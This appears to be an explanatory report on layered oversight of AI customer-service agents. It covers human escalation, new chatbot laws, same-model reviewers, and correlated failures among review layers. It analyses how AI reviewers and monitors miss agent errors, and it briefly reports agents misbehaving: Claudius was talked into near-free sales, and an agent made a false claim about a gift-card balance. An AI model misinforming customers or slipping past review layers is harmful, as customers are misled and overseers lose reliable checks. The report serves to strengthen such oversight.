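### How many employees it takes

Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations a day and escalates 6% of them to employees, who spend 12 minutes on each. The 600 escalated cases take 120 staff hours a day. If each employee spends six hours a day on cases, the company needs 20 employees.

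False blocks can change this figure quickly. Suppose 100 of the 600 cases really need a person, and the other 500 were escalated because a layer wrongly stopped the agent. If false blocks double, the total rises to 1,100 cases and 220 hours, although the agent is no worse than before. If only 100 of the 600 were false blocks, doubling them would bring the total to 140 hours. A company therefore has to know why its cases were escalated before it tightens a layer, and every layer it adds brings more false blocks. The 980 needless transfers in the distress example would take 196 hours, more than the original 600 cases take.

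Daily totals also hide the busy hours. If 600 cases are spread evenly over ten hours, they keep 12 employees continuously busy, so having 14 on duty seems like enough. But if a storm cancels flights and 120 customers ask for a person within an hour, 14 employees can finish only 70 cases in that time. Fifty customers are still waiting at the end of the hour, and the last of them will wait about 43 minutes more. Few companies staff for their worst hour, so most need a way to offer a callback at a definite time.

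If a good handover note saves the employee two of the 12 minutes, the company saves 20 staff hours a day.

### Whether the employee catches the mistake

Escalation only works as a safeguard if the employee notices what the agent got wrong. Employees are less likely to notice when they have too many cases or too little information.

If most cases that reach employees turn out to be fine, employees may start approving them without looking. Chen and colleagues cite warnings in research going back to 1997 that frequent requests for confirmation lead to alarm fatigue and to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without checking them. A needless escalation may therefore make the employee less careful with the next case.

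Employees lack information when they rely on the agent's summary. Suppose our passenger did have insurance, but the agent misread the booking and wrote "no insurance" in its note. Even a careful employee who reads only the note will reach the same conclusion, because the note contains no sign of the error. A checker that sees only a tool call has the same problem. If only half of employees open the booking, and those who do catch 80% of such errors, employees catch 40% overall.

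There is little direct evidence on how customer-service staff behave. Chen and colleagues measured whether their model sent an action to a person at the right time, but not how well the person then decided. Atreya and colleagues measured whether customers went to the right team. τ²-bench doesn't simulate an employee, so it counts a correct transfer as a success without testing what happens next. The common belief that a person will catch what the software missed is therefore mostly an assumption in customer service.

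A company can test this cheaply by planting known errors in the notes for practice cases and comparing employees who see the note first with employees who see the booking first.

Draft rules in Colorado suggest a way to reduce the problem. The state has a new law on automated tools that influence decisions such as hiring. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), one standard under consideration would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the outcome agreed with it. An employer could rebut this by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. For expensive exceptions, an airline could likewise have employees open the booking and note their own view before they read the agent's. This takes longer, so it would make little sense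 for a seat change.

### A legal right to ask for a person

California's governor signed AB 1609, a law on customer-service chatbots, on 28 September 2026. It sets no start date, so it takes effect on the state's usual date, 1 January 2027. New York City proposed rules on the same subject in October 2026 but had not adopted them by 26 November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

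The California column below follows the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The New York column follows National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*, Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) and Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida” en la atención al* (2026).

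| | California (law) | New York City (proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | More than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally | Those that use automated customer service with city consumers |
| Reaching a person | A simple way to ask, on every customer-service platform, during business hours | A one-step transfer, or instructions for reaching a person later if nobody is free |
| Time limit | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or to give an appointment within one business day | No fixed limit, but the company must offer an alternative if the queue is unreasonably long |
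| Disclosing the chatbot | If a reasonable person would probably take it for a human | In every case, promptly |
| Records | No requirement | Three years, including the conversations |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |
| Enforcement | Public prosecutors only | The city's consumer department |

Several provisions soften AB 1609. A company meets the good-faith standard if it follows commercially reasonable practices designed to comply. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and no company has to open a phone line it doesn't already have. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are exempt, as are utilities that comply with certain state service rules. But once a customer has reached an employee, the company must also try in good faith to keep each further wait under 15 minutes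 and all waiting under an hour.

Many descriptions of the law are out of date because legislators changed it several times. For example, the summary in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) mentions the 15 minutes but not the appointment option. It also says that the attorney general may write further regulations, but the final text on the same page doesn't include that power.

The bill's sponsor, a branch of the trade union Communications Workers of America, argued that chatbots often fail to understand complex problems and leave customers in repetitive loops, sometimes when their health or employment is at stake. The union also said it wants to protect its members' jobs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) also cites an Ipsos survey in which 35% of respondents said that chatbots solved their problems effectively and 88% preferred a human.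 The survey dates from about 2024, so it is weak evidence about how well current agents perform, though customers may well still prefer a human.

Opponents mostly objected to the deadlines. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called them too rigid; the bill then required a connection within five minutes. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, warned that time limits would rush employees into mistakes and compromise data security.

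The objection to the five-minute rule was serious, since even a well-staffed company would have broken the rule for most of the afternoon in the storm example. The appointment option largely answers it. The worry about rushed employees is harder to dismiss. A company can shorten its queue by hiring more people or by spending less time on each case, and the second is cheaper. Employees under that pressure are also more likely to read the agent's note without checking the booking.

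New York's proposal goes further in some ways. A company that offers neither the one-step transfer nor the listed alternatives would be presumed to have acted deceptively unless it could show otherwise. Customers would not have to explain why they want a person. The proposal also covers a company that advertises customer service and then answers inquiries with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". This could include false answers like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave, which AB 1609 doesn't address. Steven Fulop, who heads a business group in the city, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem, and the published accounts of the proposal don't explain how.

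Much of this may not apply to airlines. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the New York rules would not cover companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks, though National Law Review treats coverage of banks as unsettled. AB 1609 has no exemption for airlines, though federal law may limit what a state can require of them.

Neither set of rules requires the person who answers to have the authority to solve the customer's problem. National Law Review reports that Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that human representatives will solve customers' problems if they have to follow a script or lack authority. Our passenger could reach an employee within 15 minutes, explain about their father again, and learn that only a supervisor can waive the fare rule. The airline would have met California's deadline without bringing the passenger any closer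 to a decision. Cases that need an exception should go straight to someone who can grant one, so the transfer has to include the reason for the handover, and the software has to use that reason to choose the queue.

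## Why a reviewer built on a similar model counts as a separate layer

An employee who reopens a booking is clearly separate from the agent, but a reviewer is harder to classify when it runs on the same model that wrote the proposal. All the main PolicyGuard results come from such pairs. Kang and colleagues matched the models so that a strong reviewer couldn't inflate the results by correcting a weak agent's mistakes. That makes sense in an experiment, but it doesn't settle whether a company should do the same.

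What a language model writes depends on its weights, the numbers fixed during training, and on the text it works from. Two calls to the same model share the same weights but can work from very different text. A second call therefore has a good chance of catching a mistake that came from the agent's text, such as a rule lost in a long conversation, but it will tend to repeat a mistake that came from the weights, such as a misreading of a phrase in the policy.

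### What a second call changes

The reviewer has a narrower task than the agent. It only has to decide whether the policy allows one cancellation, while the agent has to work out what the passenger wants, choose tools, write replies and keep track of several requests at once.

The reviewer also starts with a fresh context. If the agent wrote "I can cancel that for you" three messages ago, that offer is part of the text it is continuing, and a cancellation is the natural next step. The reviewer reads the same offer in the transcript of a conversation it took no part in.

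The reviewer's instructions can be stricter than the agent's. PolicyGuard's reviewer has to find evidence for each requirement, so it is more likely to detect that the agent never looked up a record.

Developers train models to be helpful to the person they are talking to, so a grieving passenger's third request puts pressure on the agent to agree. The reviewer reads the same pleas, but it writes its verdict for a program, and the passenger can't argue with the reviewer. The software also won't run the cancellation without the reviewer's approval, whereas an agent that only checks itself can go ahead even if it finds problems with its own proposal.

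The reviewer doesn't have to be a different model, and many of the agents' mistakes do seem to be of the kind a fresh call can catch. Without a reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 70% of its attempts at the airline tasks but solved only 48% of the tasks all four times, so it sometimes failed tasks it was able to solve. With a second Gemini call as reviewer, the share of tasks solved every time rose to 60%, although average success stayed at about 70%.

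The average didn't move because the reviewer helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It brought Gemini to a perfect score on the tasks that require a refusal, but the published figures imply that average success on the tasks that require action fell from at least 48% to 41%.

### What a second call shares

Suppose our passenger had bought insurance. The policy would then allow a cancellation for health reasons, but it would be unclear whether a father's death counts as one. If the agent's model classifies the death as a health reason, a second call to the same model will probably do so too, even if it works carefully through a checklist.

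Something like this seems to have happened while Kang and colleagues were preparing PolicyGuard. One model call wrote the wrong baggage allowance into the checklists, and the call that corrected the checklists missed the error. They caution that agreement between the two calls is not independent validation.

A model may also give higher ratings to reasoning that resembles its own. If the agent argues for a refund the way the reviewer would have, the reviewer may judge the argument sound for that reason alone.

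Even when the models differ, the reviewer can pick up the agent's errors from the text they share. The reviewer's transcript includes what the agent has told the customer, and in the gift-card case described earlier, the reviewer accepted the agent's false claim about the balance. PolicyGuard also shortens messages of more than 1,500 characters before the reviewer reads them, so the reviewer may not see a detail late in a long message.

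### When GPT 5.4 rechecked itself

Kang and colleagues compared two ways of checking the changes GPT 5.4 proposed to records. In the self-check, the software returned each proposal to the same agent, with the policy and the checklist, and asked it to look again. In the other, a separate GPT 5.4 call had to approve the change.

| GPT 5.4 on the airline tasks | PASS^4 | Reliable refusals (of 24) | Reliable completions (of 26) |
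|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 46% | 18 | 5 |
| The agent rechecks its own proposal, with policy and checklist | 50% | 20 | 5 |
| A separate call decides, with policy only | 48% | 22 | 2 |
| A separate call decides, with policy and checklist | 58% | 24 | 5 |

The self-check gained 4 points and the separate call gained 12. Both used the same weights, policy and checklist, so the additional 8 points must come from the way the review was set up, or from chance.

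The separate call had a fresh context, a prompt that cast it as a compliance checker, and the power to block. The researchers changed all three together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Removing them one at a time would take little work. For instance, to remove the power to block, a fresh call could give advice that the agent is free to ignore.

Chance is also hard to rule out as the cause of the 8-point gap, which comes from four refusal tasks. The separate reviewer passed all 24 refusal tasks, and the self-check passed 20. If the two methods were equally good, all four differences would favour the same method one time in eight. Kang and colleagues add that they tested only GPT 5.4 and one way of asking for a self-check.

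In the third row, a separate call with only the raw policy did slightly worse overall than the self-check, because it refused more and completed less. Separating the reviewer seems to have made it stricter, and the checklist kept it from blocking permitted changes.

The later PolicyGuide experiment, on 40 telecom tasks, found a much larger difference in the same direction. GPT 5.4 scored 33% with the workflow graph in its own prompt and 68% when a GPT 5.4 reviewer used the graph to advise it. The reviewer also had code to track its place in the graph, so this comparison isolates the effect of a separate reviewer less well, but a difference of 14 tasks out of 40 is hard to attribute to chance.

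A second call to the same model can therefore be a useful layer. These experiments can't show whether a different model would have been better, because Kang and colleagues never paired an agent with a reviewer from another developer. In the closest test, they had different models write the checklist for a Gemini agent and reviewer. Gemini passed nine of 26 action tasks in both of two attempts with the policy alone, nine with a checklist written by Gemini, and ten with one written by Claude. That difference is too small to mean anything.

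### Verifier gain

For evidence on different models, one has to leave customer service. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used 37 open models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. One model, the solver, answered a question, and another judged whether the answer was correct. They measured the benefit as verifier gain:

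gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all the solver's answers that are correct)

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right. A reviewer from another model family accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 54 are right, or 73%, a gain of 13 points. If the solver reviews its own work and also accepts 54 right answers, but accepts 34 wrong ones, then 54 of 88 accepted answers are right, or 61%, a gain of about 1 point.

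A reviewer's gain is a more useful measure than its accuracy. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a reviewer that approves everything is also right 95% of the time, but its gain is zero.

Verifier gain predicts how much results improve if the solver keeps trying until the reviewer accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of models and up to ten tries per question. The actual improvement followed the prediction more closely as the number of tries increased.

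Verifier gain has limits as a guide for a company. If an agent can retry without penalty, rejecting a right answer only means another try. But if a reviewer blocks a correct cancellation, an airline agent may refuse the customer or transfer them instead of trying again. A reviewer can therefore have a good verifier gain and still cause too many false blocks.

### Across families and within them

Models gained the least from reviewing their own work, somewhat more from review by another model in the same family (related models of different sizes, such as the Qwen3 models), and the most from review by a model in a different family. For the strongest reasoning models in the study, self-review added almost nothing.

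To find the reason, Lu and colleagues examined the wrong answers that reviewers accepted. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The researchers also used an embedding model to measure how similar two models' written solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more often one model accepted the other's mistakes. This held even between models from different families, so a reviewer from another family may still be similar enough to miss the agent's mistakes.

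Another reason is that some models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model mostly repeats the first. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Part of the difference between families may come from how accurate the solvers are. A strong model reviewing itself has few mistakes to catch, while many of the solvers it reviews from other families are weaker. For example, a reviewer that accepts 90% of right answers and half of wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers by 13 points for a solver that is right 60% of the time, but by only 4 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Lu and colleagues averaged over each group of solvers without matching them for accuracy, so the averages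 probably overstate the benefit of switching families. The findings on accepted mistakes and similar solutions are better evidence of a real bias.

Reviewers helped most with mathematics and logic, where an answer is often easier to check than to find, as with a Sudoku. They helped least with factual recall, because a model that lacks the relevant fact can't detect a wrong answer either.

### Six models judge one another's mistakes

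Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, avoided the problem of unequal solvers by looking only at wrong answers. They had six small open models answer questions about medical images, such as which organ shows an abnormality. All six models then judged every wrong answer, each time in a fresh context and without being told which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers.

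Their analysis accounted for differences in how readily models accept mistakes and how believable each model's mistakes are. They expressed a model's remaining extra tendency to accept its own mistakes as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no extra tendency. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The last column below converts each ratio into the probability that a model accepts its own mistake, assuming it would accept the same mistake half the time if another model had made it.

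| Model | Odds ratio for its own mistakes (95% interval) | 50% acceptance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 90% |

This is the strongest evidence against treating a same-model reviewer as fully separate. All six models showed the effect, even though they had a fresh context and didn't know whose answer they were judging.

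The cause is less clear, since a model might favour its own style whether the answer is right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and found that models favoured their own answers in both halves. The preference was about 7 points stronger for wrong answers on average (95% interval 2 to 12), but it varied from 26 points stronger for Gemma to 7 points weaker for Phi. Both a general preference and shared blind spots could contribute.

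Hiding the proposed answer helped very little. When the models solved the question again without seeing their first answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the old mistake or were compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, 8% of the second attempts were correct. The models repeated their mistakes on their own, not because the first answer had misled them.

### Giving the reviewer a smaller question

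Jin and colleagues got better results when they changed what they asked the model. In a small test with 40 images, five models judged statements about whether a marked region lay left or right of the middle, or above or below it. The models judged correctly in 48% of attempts with no help, 44% when given a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question.

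They then built a procedure called MirageCheck around this idea, using the same model for every step. The model answers the question again, and a separate call identifies what detail in the image would distinguish the two answers. Another call examines the image for that detail without access to either answer. A final call determines which answer the observation supports.

MirageCheck cut the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%. The published averages imply that it also cut the share of right answers accepted from 84% to 62%. That tradeoff might be acceptable in a medical system, but it would not be for an airline, because it would mean blocking more than a third of the agent's correct actions.

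The idea should work better with bookings than with X-rays. The software could first use a separate model call to find out when the customer bought the ticket and whether it is insured, instead of asking a reviewer whether a cancellation is right. That call would see the reservation but not the agent's proposal. Code can often answer such questions directly, without a model.

Jin and colleagues also used the ordinary reviewer's verdicts as feedback for five rounds of revision. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the reviewer kept approving most of the wrong answers. More rounds with the same reviewer don't fix mistakes that it fails to detect.

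### When the same model can tell

Self-review isn't always this poor. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked small open models to answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. He compared that judgment with a signal that takes less computation, the probability the model had already given to its answer. The scores below are the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

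| Model and test | Probability averaged over the answer's length | Total probability | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, school science | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Phi-2, school science | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-7B, common misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Phi-2, common misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama, common misconceptions | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

On school science questions, which take some reasoning, Qwen-7B was good at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Among the half of its answers with the highest confidence after self-review, 12% were wrong, compared with 40% of all its answers.

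The second test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people get wrong because they believe a popular myth. On this test, self-review did worse than the total probability for all three models in the table. TinyLlama's confidence was higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones. Slightly rewording the self-review request raised a smaller Qwen model's score from 0.55 to 0.62.

Phalod does not claim that the difference between reasoning slips and false beliefs caused these results, because the two tests differ in other ways. He also says the findings may not carry over to open-ended answers or tool use. Still, they are consistent with a second call sharing the first one's beliefs.

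Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared methods for choosing among twelve answers that a Qwen3 model wrote to each question. Having a model score the candidates was the weakest method on most of the seven tests. It was usually better to have several models from different developers solve the question separately, without seeing the candidates, and take the answer most of them gave.

That paper's most impressive result comes from a one-year set of 30 competition mathematics questions. The other models' answers closed the whole gap between simple majority voting and a perfect choice among the twelve candidates, but that gap was only six questions. On 198 graduate science questions, those answers closed only 2.6 of a possible 19.7 points. Liu's models also did no reviewing, so the result supports a second opinion formed independently more than it supports a reviewer that reads the first opinion.

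### How close these tests are to customer service

In most of these tests, the reviewer saw only a question and an answer and had to rely on its own knowledge, but a customer-service reviewer has the policy and the customer's records in its prompt. Checking that a ticket is three weeks old and uninsured is closer to checking a Sudoku grid than to recalling a fact, so a same-model reviewer should do better here than the results on factual questions suggest. PolicyGuard's perfect score on refusals fits this.

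But the records don't help with unclear wording, which is common in company policies. Whether a death in the family counts as a health reason depends on how the model interprets the words, much as its answer to a question about a popular myth depends on whether it treats the myth as true. A second call to the same model is least likely to give a different answer in cases like this.

The tests also omit most of the conversation. Lu and colleagues leave multi-turn work with feedback to future research. An agent can fail by asking no questions, looking up the wrong order or giving up too early, and tests that score answers to fixed questions don't measure these failures.

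Most of the models were also small and open. The largest in the study by Lu and colleagues had 72 billion parameters, and those in the medical study had about four to eight billion. The bias may be weaker or stronger in newer commercial models. In Lu and colleagues' study, stronger models accepted more of their own family's mistakes, so progress may not remove the problem.

The limited evidence from agents doesn't clearly favour a reviewer from another developer. In the randomised experiment by Sawarni and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna's reviews of lookups helped GPT-5 nano, from the same developer, more than they helped Claude Haiku 5.5, most likely because GPT-5 nano made more mistakes for a stronger model to fix. The weaker results with GPT 5.4-mini as PolicyGuard's reviewer also suggest that a reviewer's ability can matter more than its family.

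### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic has tried putting one agent in charge of another in a real but very small business. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a shop in the company's office. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack to ask for products or report delays, so part of its work was customer service. According to The Decoder, Claudius lost money in the first phase, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for almost nothing.

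For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash, with the stated aim of putting Claudius under more pressure to perform. The CEO had a tool for setting objectives. The Decoder reports that it also approved strategies and that the shop became profitable.

This is weak evidence for supervision by a second agent. Between the phases, Anthropic also moved to newer Claude models, opened shops in New York and London, and gave Claudius better tools, any of which could account for the profit. The CEO's job also differed from a reviewer's. A manager that sets a profit target may make a shopkeeper less generous overall, but it doesn't check each discount against a written rule before the sale goes through. Code that blocks sales below cost is a better way to prevent giveaway prices.

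### Separate in some respects

A reviewer built on a similar model can be separate from the agent in some respects and not in others, and each kind of separation guards against different mistakes.

| What can differ | How to separate it | Mistakes it should catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A prompt written for reviewing, with a checklist for each action | Skipped steps, rules lost in a long conversation | PolicyGuard scored higher with a checklist, though clearly so only for GPT 5.4 |
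| Inputs | Records fetched again by code; the agent's own claims don't count as evidence | Wrong facts that the agent has stated or assumed | Indirect: PolicyGuard's two false approvals, and the coordinate test with medical images |
| Authority | Software runs no change without approval | Changes the agent would make despite a warning | Part of the difference between 4 and 12 points in the self-check experiment |
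| Model | A model of similar ability from another developer | Misread rules, familiar but faulty reasoning | Good for quiz questions and images, missing for PolicyGuard |

The measures in the first three rows should come first because they cost little and a company can have all of them while using one model. A second call to the same model, with its own checklist, fresh records and the power to block, would be more separate in practice than a reviewer from another developer that reads only the agent's summary and whose advice the agent may ignore.

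Using a different model as the reviewer costs more, because the company has to pay and monitor a second supplier. That supplier also receives the customers' conversations. The new reviewer may also be worse, since a prompt that works for one model can fail with another. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which mistakes still get through. If they are mostly skipped lookups and missing confirmations, a better checklist or a rule check is cheaper. If the agent and reviewer keep agreeing on the same wrong reading of a rule, the company should first try rewriting the rule, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead any model. A different reviewer makes most sense for misreadings that remain after the wording is clear.

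## How often the layers fail together

A company pays for a second reviewer on every message, so it needs to know how many more errors two reviewers will catch than one. That depends on how many errors each reviewer misses and how often they miss the same ones.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the airline's agent writes 10,000 replies and gets 400 of them wrong. A reviewer that misses 20% of wrong replies lets 80 through. The airline then adds a second reviewer that also misses 20%, and allows either one to block a reply, so a wrong reply reaches the customer only if both miss it. If they miss errors independently, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 80, and 16 get through.

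If their misses overlap, more get through. Let X be 1 when the first reviewer misses an error and 0 when it catches it, and let Y be the same for the second reviewer. X and Y each have an average of p, the miss rate, and a variance of p(1 − p). The share of errors that both miss is the average of X·Y, which equals p² plus the covariance of X and Y. The correlation r is that covariance divided by p(1 − p), so the share that both miss is

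p² + r·p(1 − p).

The correlation r between the two reviewers' misses ranges from 0, when the misses are independent, to 1, when both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. If each reviewer misses p = 20% of errors and r = 0.5, both miss p² + rp(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.08 = 12% of them. Out of 400 wrong replies, 48 then get through, three times the 16 that would if the misses were independent.

In this formula, r is also the fraction of the second reviewer's benefit lost to the overlap. An independent second reviewer (r = 0) would catch 64 of the 80 errors the first one missed. With r = 0.5, the second reviewer would catch 32, and with r = 1 it would catch none.

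Once the first reviewer has missed an error, the second misses it with probability p + r(1 − p), which is 60% here. An independent second reviewer that missed 60% of all errors would catch just as many of the errors the first one missed. So a company might do better with a weaker reviewer that fails on different cases, as long as it doesn't block many more correct replies.

For two layers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the share that both miss is

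p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

When two layers have different miss rates, even a moderate correlation (r) between their misses can mean complete overlap. If one layer misses 5% of errors and the other misses 20%, at most 5% of errors can get past both, so r can't exceed about 0.46. At that value, the weaker layer misses every error the stronger one misses.

### What happens to correct replies

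The other 9,600 replies are correct. Suppose each reviewer wrongly blocks a share q = 2% of them. Since either reviewer can block a reply, the share blocked is the sum of the two rates minus the overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

2q − (q² + r·q(1 − q)).

| | One reviewer | Two, independent | Two, r = 0.5 | Two, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies that get through | 80 | 16 | 48 | 80 |
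| Correct replies blocked | 192 | 380 | 286 | 192 |

When any layer can block a reply, correlated layers catch fewer errors but also block fewer correct replies. If r is the same for both kinds of error, the second reviewer's extra catches and false blocks shrink in the same proportion. An independent second reviewer catches 64 more errors and blocks 188 more correct replies, while a correlated one catches 32 more and blocks 94 more. Either way, the airline accepts about three false blocks for each extra error caught, compared with 0.6 for the first reviewer. The correlated second reviewer costs the airline as much as an independent one but catches half as many extra errors.

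If the airline instead blocked a reply only when both reviewers objected, correlation would have the opposite effect. Independent reviewers would let 144 errors through and block about four correct replies, while correlated reviewers would let 112 errors through and block 98 correct replies. Either pair would let more errors through than one reviewer alone.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

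Engineers studied this problem in software long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more.

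Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 joint failures. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

More than one programmer made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed incomplete knowledge of geometry, and thought that none of the common faults came from the specification. Programs from different universities also shared failures, so having different teachers had not prevented them.

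Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. They had been fairly modest in their original conclusion, writing that the result might not extend to other programs and that several versions could still be worth having even if less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted.

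Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Across a million tests, the programs produced 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had considered sound.

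Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in the million tests, while the average group of three failed 131 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the gain expected from independent failures is achieved in practice. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. If a second reviewer kept 44% of its benefit, r would be 0.56. This is only a rough guide, because a majority vote works differently from two reviewers who can each block, but it suggests that 0.5 is a reasonable value for planning.

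Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that failures are independent at the reliability needed in systems where a failure can kill. A customer-service company has an easier problem because its layers make enough mistakes for it to count the ones they share.

### Some cases are harder than others

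The programs in these experiments could fail together even if their programmers had nothing in common. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this can happen just because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programs that fail on an input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a randomly chosen program. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

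E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

This is the formula for two reviewers, with the variance of the difficulty in place of r·p(1 − p). Failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, which is rare.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected of independent coins. The probability is higher because both coins are always tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

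When failures are rare, assuming that programs fail independently can greatly overstate the benefit of combining them. In one hypothetical population, a program fails on average on two inputs in 10,000. Five programs with a majority vote fail about a hundred times less often than one, but the independence formula predicts that they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over randomly chosen programs. A particular pair can do better, and they note that two programs may even fail on entirely different inputs. A company that chooses its reviewers deliberately might therefore find a pair whose failures overlap less than average.

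They also doubt that a single correlation number can describe the overlap, and with more than two reviewers it can't. The two patterns below both have a 20% miss rate and r = 0.5 but lead to very different results.

| | Some errors are hard to catch | Some errors are impossible to catch |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 errors | Each reviewer misses 60% of 133 errors and catches the other 267 | Every reviewer misses 44 errors, and each misses 10% of the other 356 |
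| Get past one reviewer | 80 | 80 |
| Get past two | 48 | 48 |
| Get past three | 29 | 45 |
| Get past ten | 1 | 44 |

In the first pattern, a third reviewer catches 19 of the remaining 48 errors. In the second, it catches about three, and even ten reviewers miss the same 44. A company should therefore read the errors that both of its reviewers missed before adding a third.

### Slices of cheese

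Safety specialists often picture layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese, an image proposed by the psychologist James Reason. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes each slice as a barrier between a hazard and a victim, and the holes as weaknesses in the barrier. The holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when holes in all the slices line up.

*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* credits the model with directing attention to latent failures, weaknesses that exist in an organisation long before an accident. If investigators blame only the last person involved, someone else will repeat the mistake. The paper also finds problems with the metaphor and with the drawing, which shows both latent failures and a worker's slip as holes. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes the model among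 those that explain accidents as a chain of events, and warns that the assumptions in any such model influence what an analysis finds.

When applied to layers of AI safeguards, the Swiss cheese model's most misleading assumption is that holes open and close at random. If they did, they would line up only by chance, and each added slice would make that less likely. But every reviewer misses the same 44 errors, as if every slice had a hole in the same place.

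### Why raw agreement misleads

How often two reviewers agree is almost useless for comparing them here, though it is probably the first thing a company will look at. In the airline example, independent reviewers would give the same verdict on 95% of the 10,000 replies, and reviewers with r = 0.5 would do so on 97.5%, yet the number of errors that get through differs threefold. Agreement is high in both cases because most replies are correct and both reviewers pass them.

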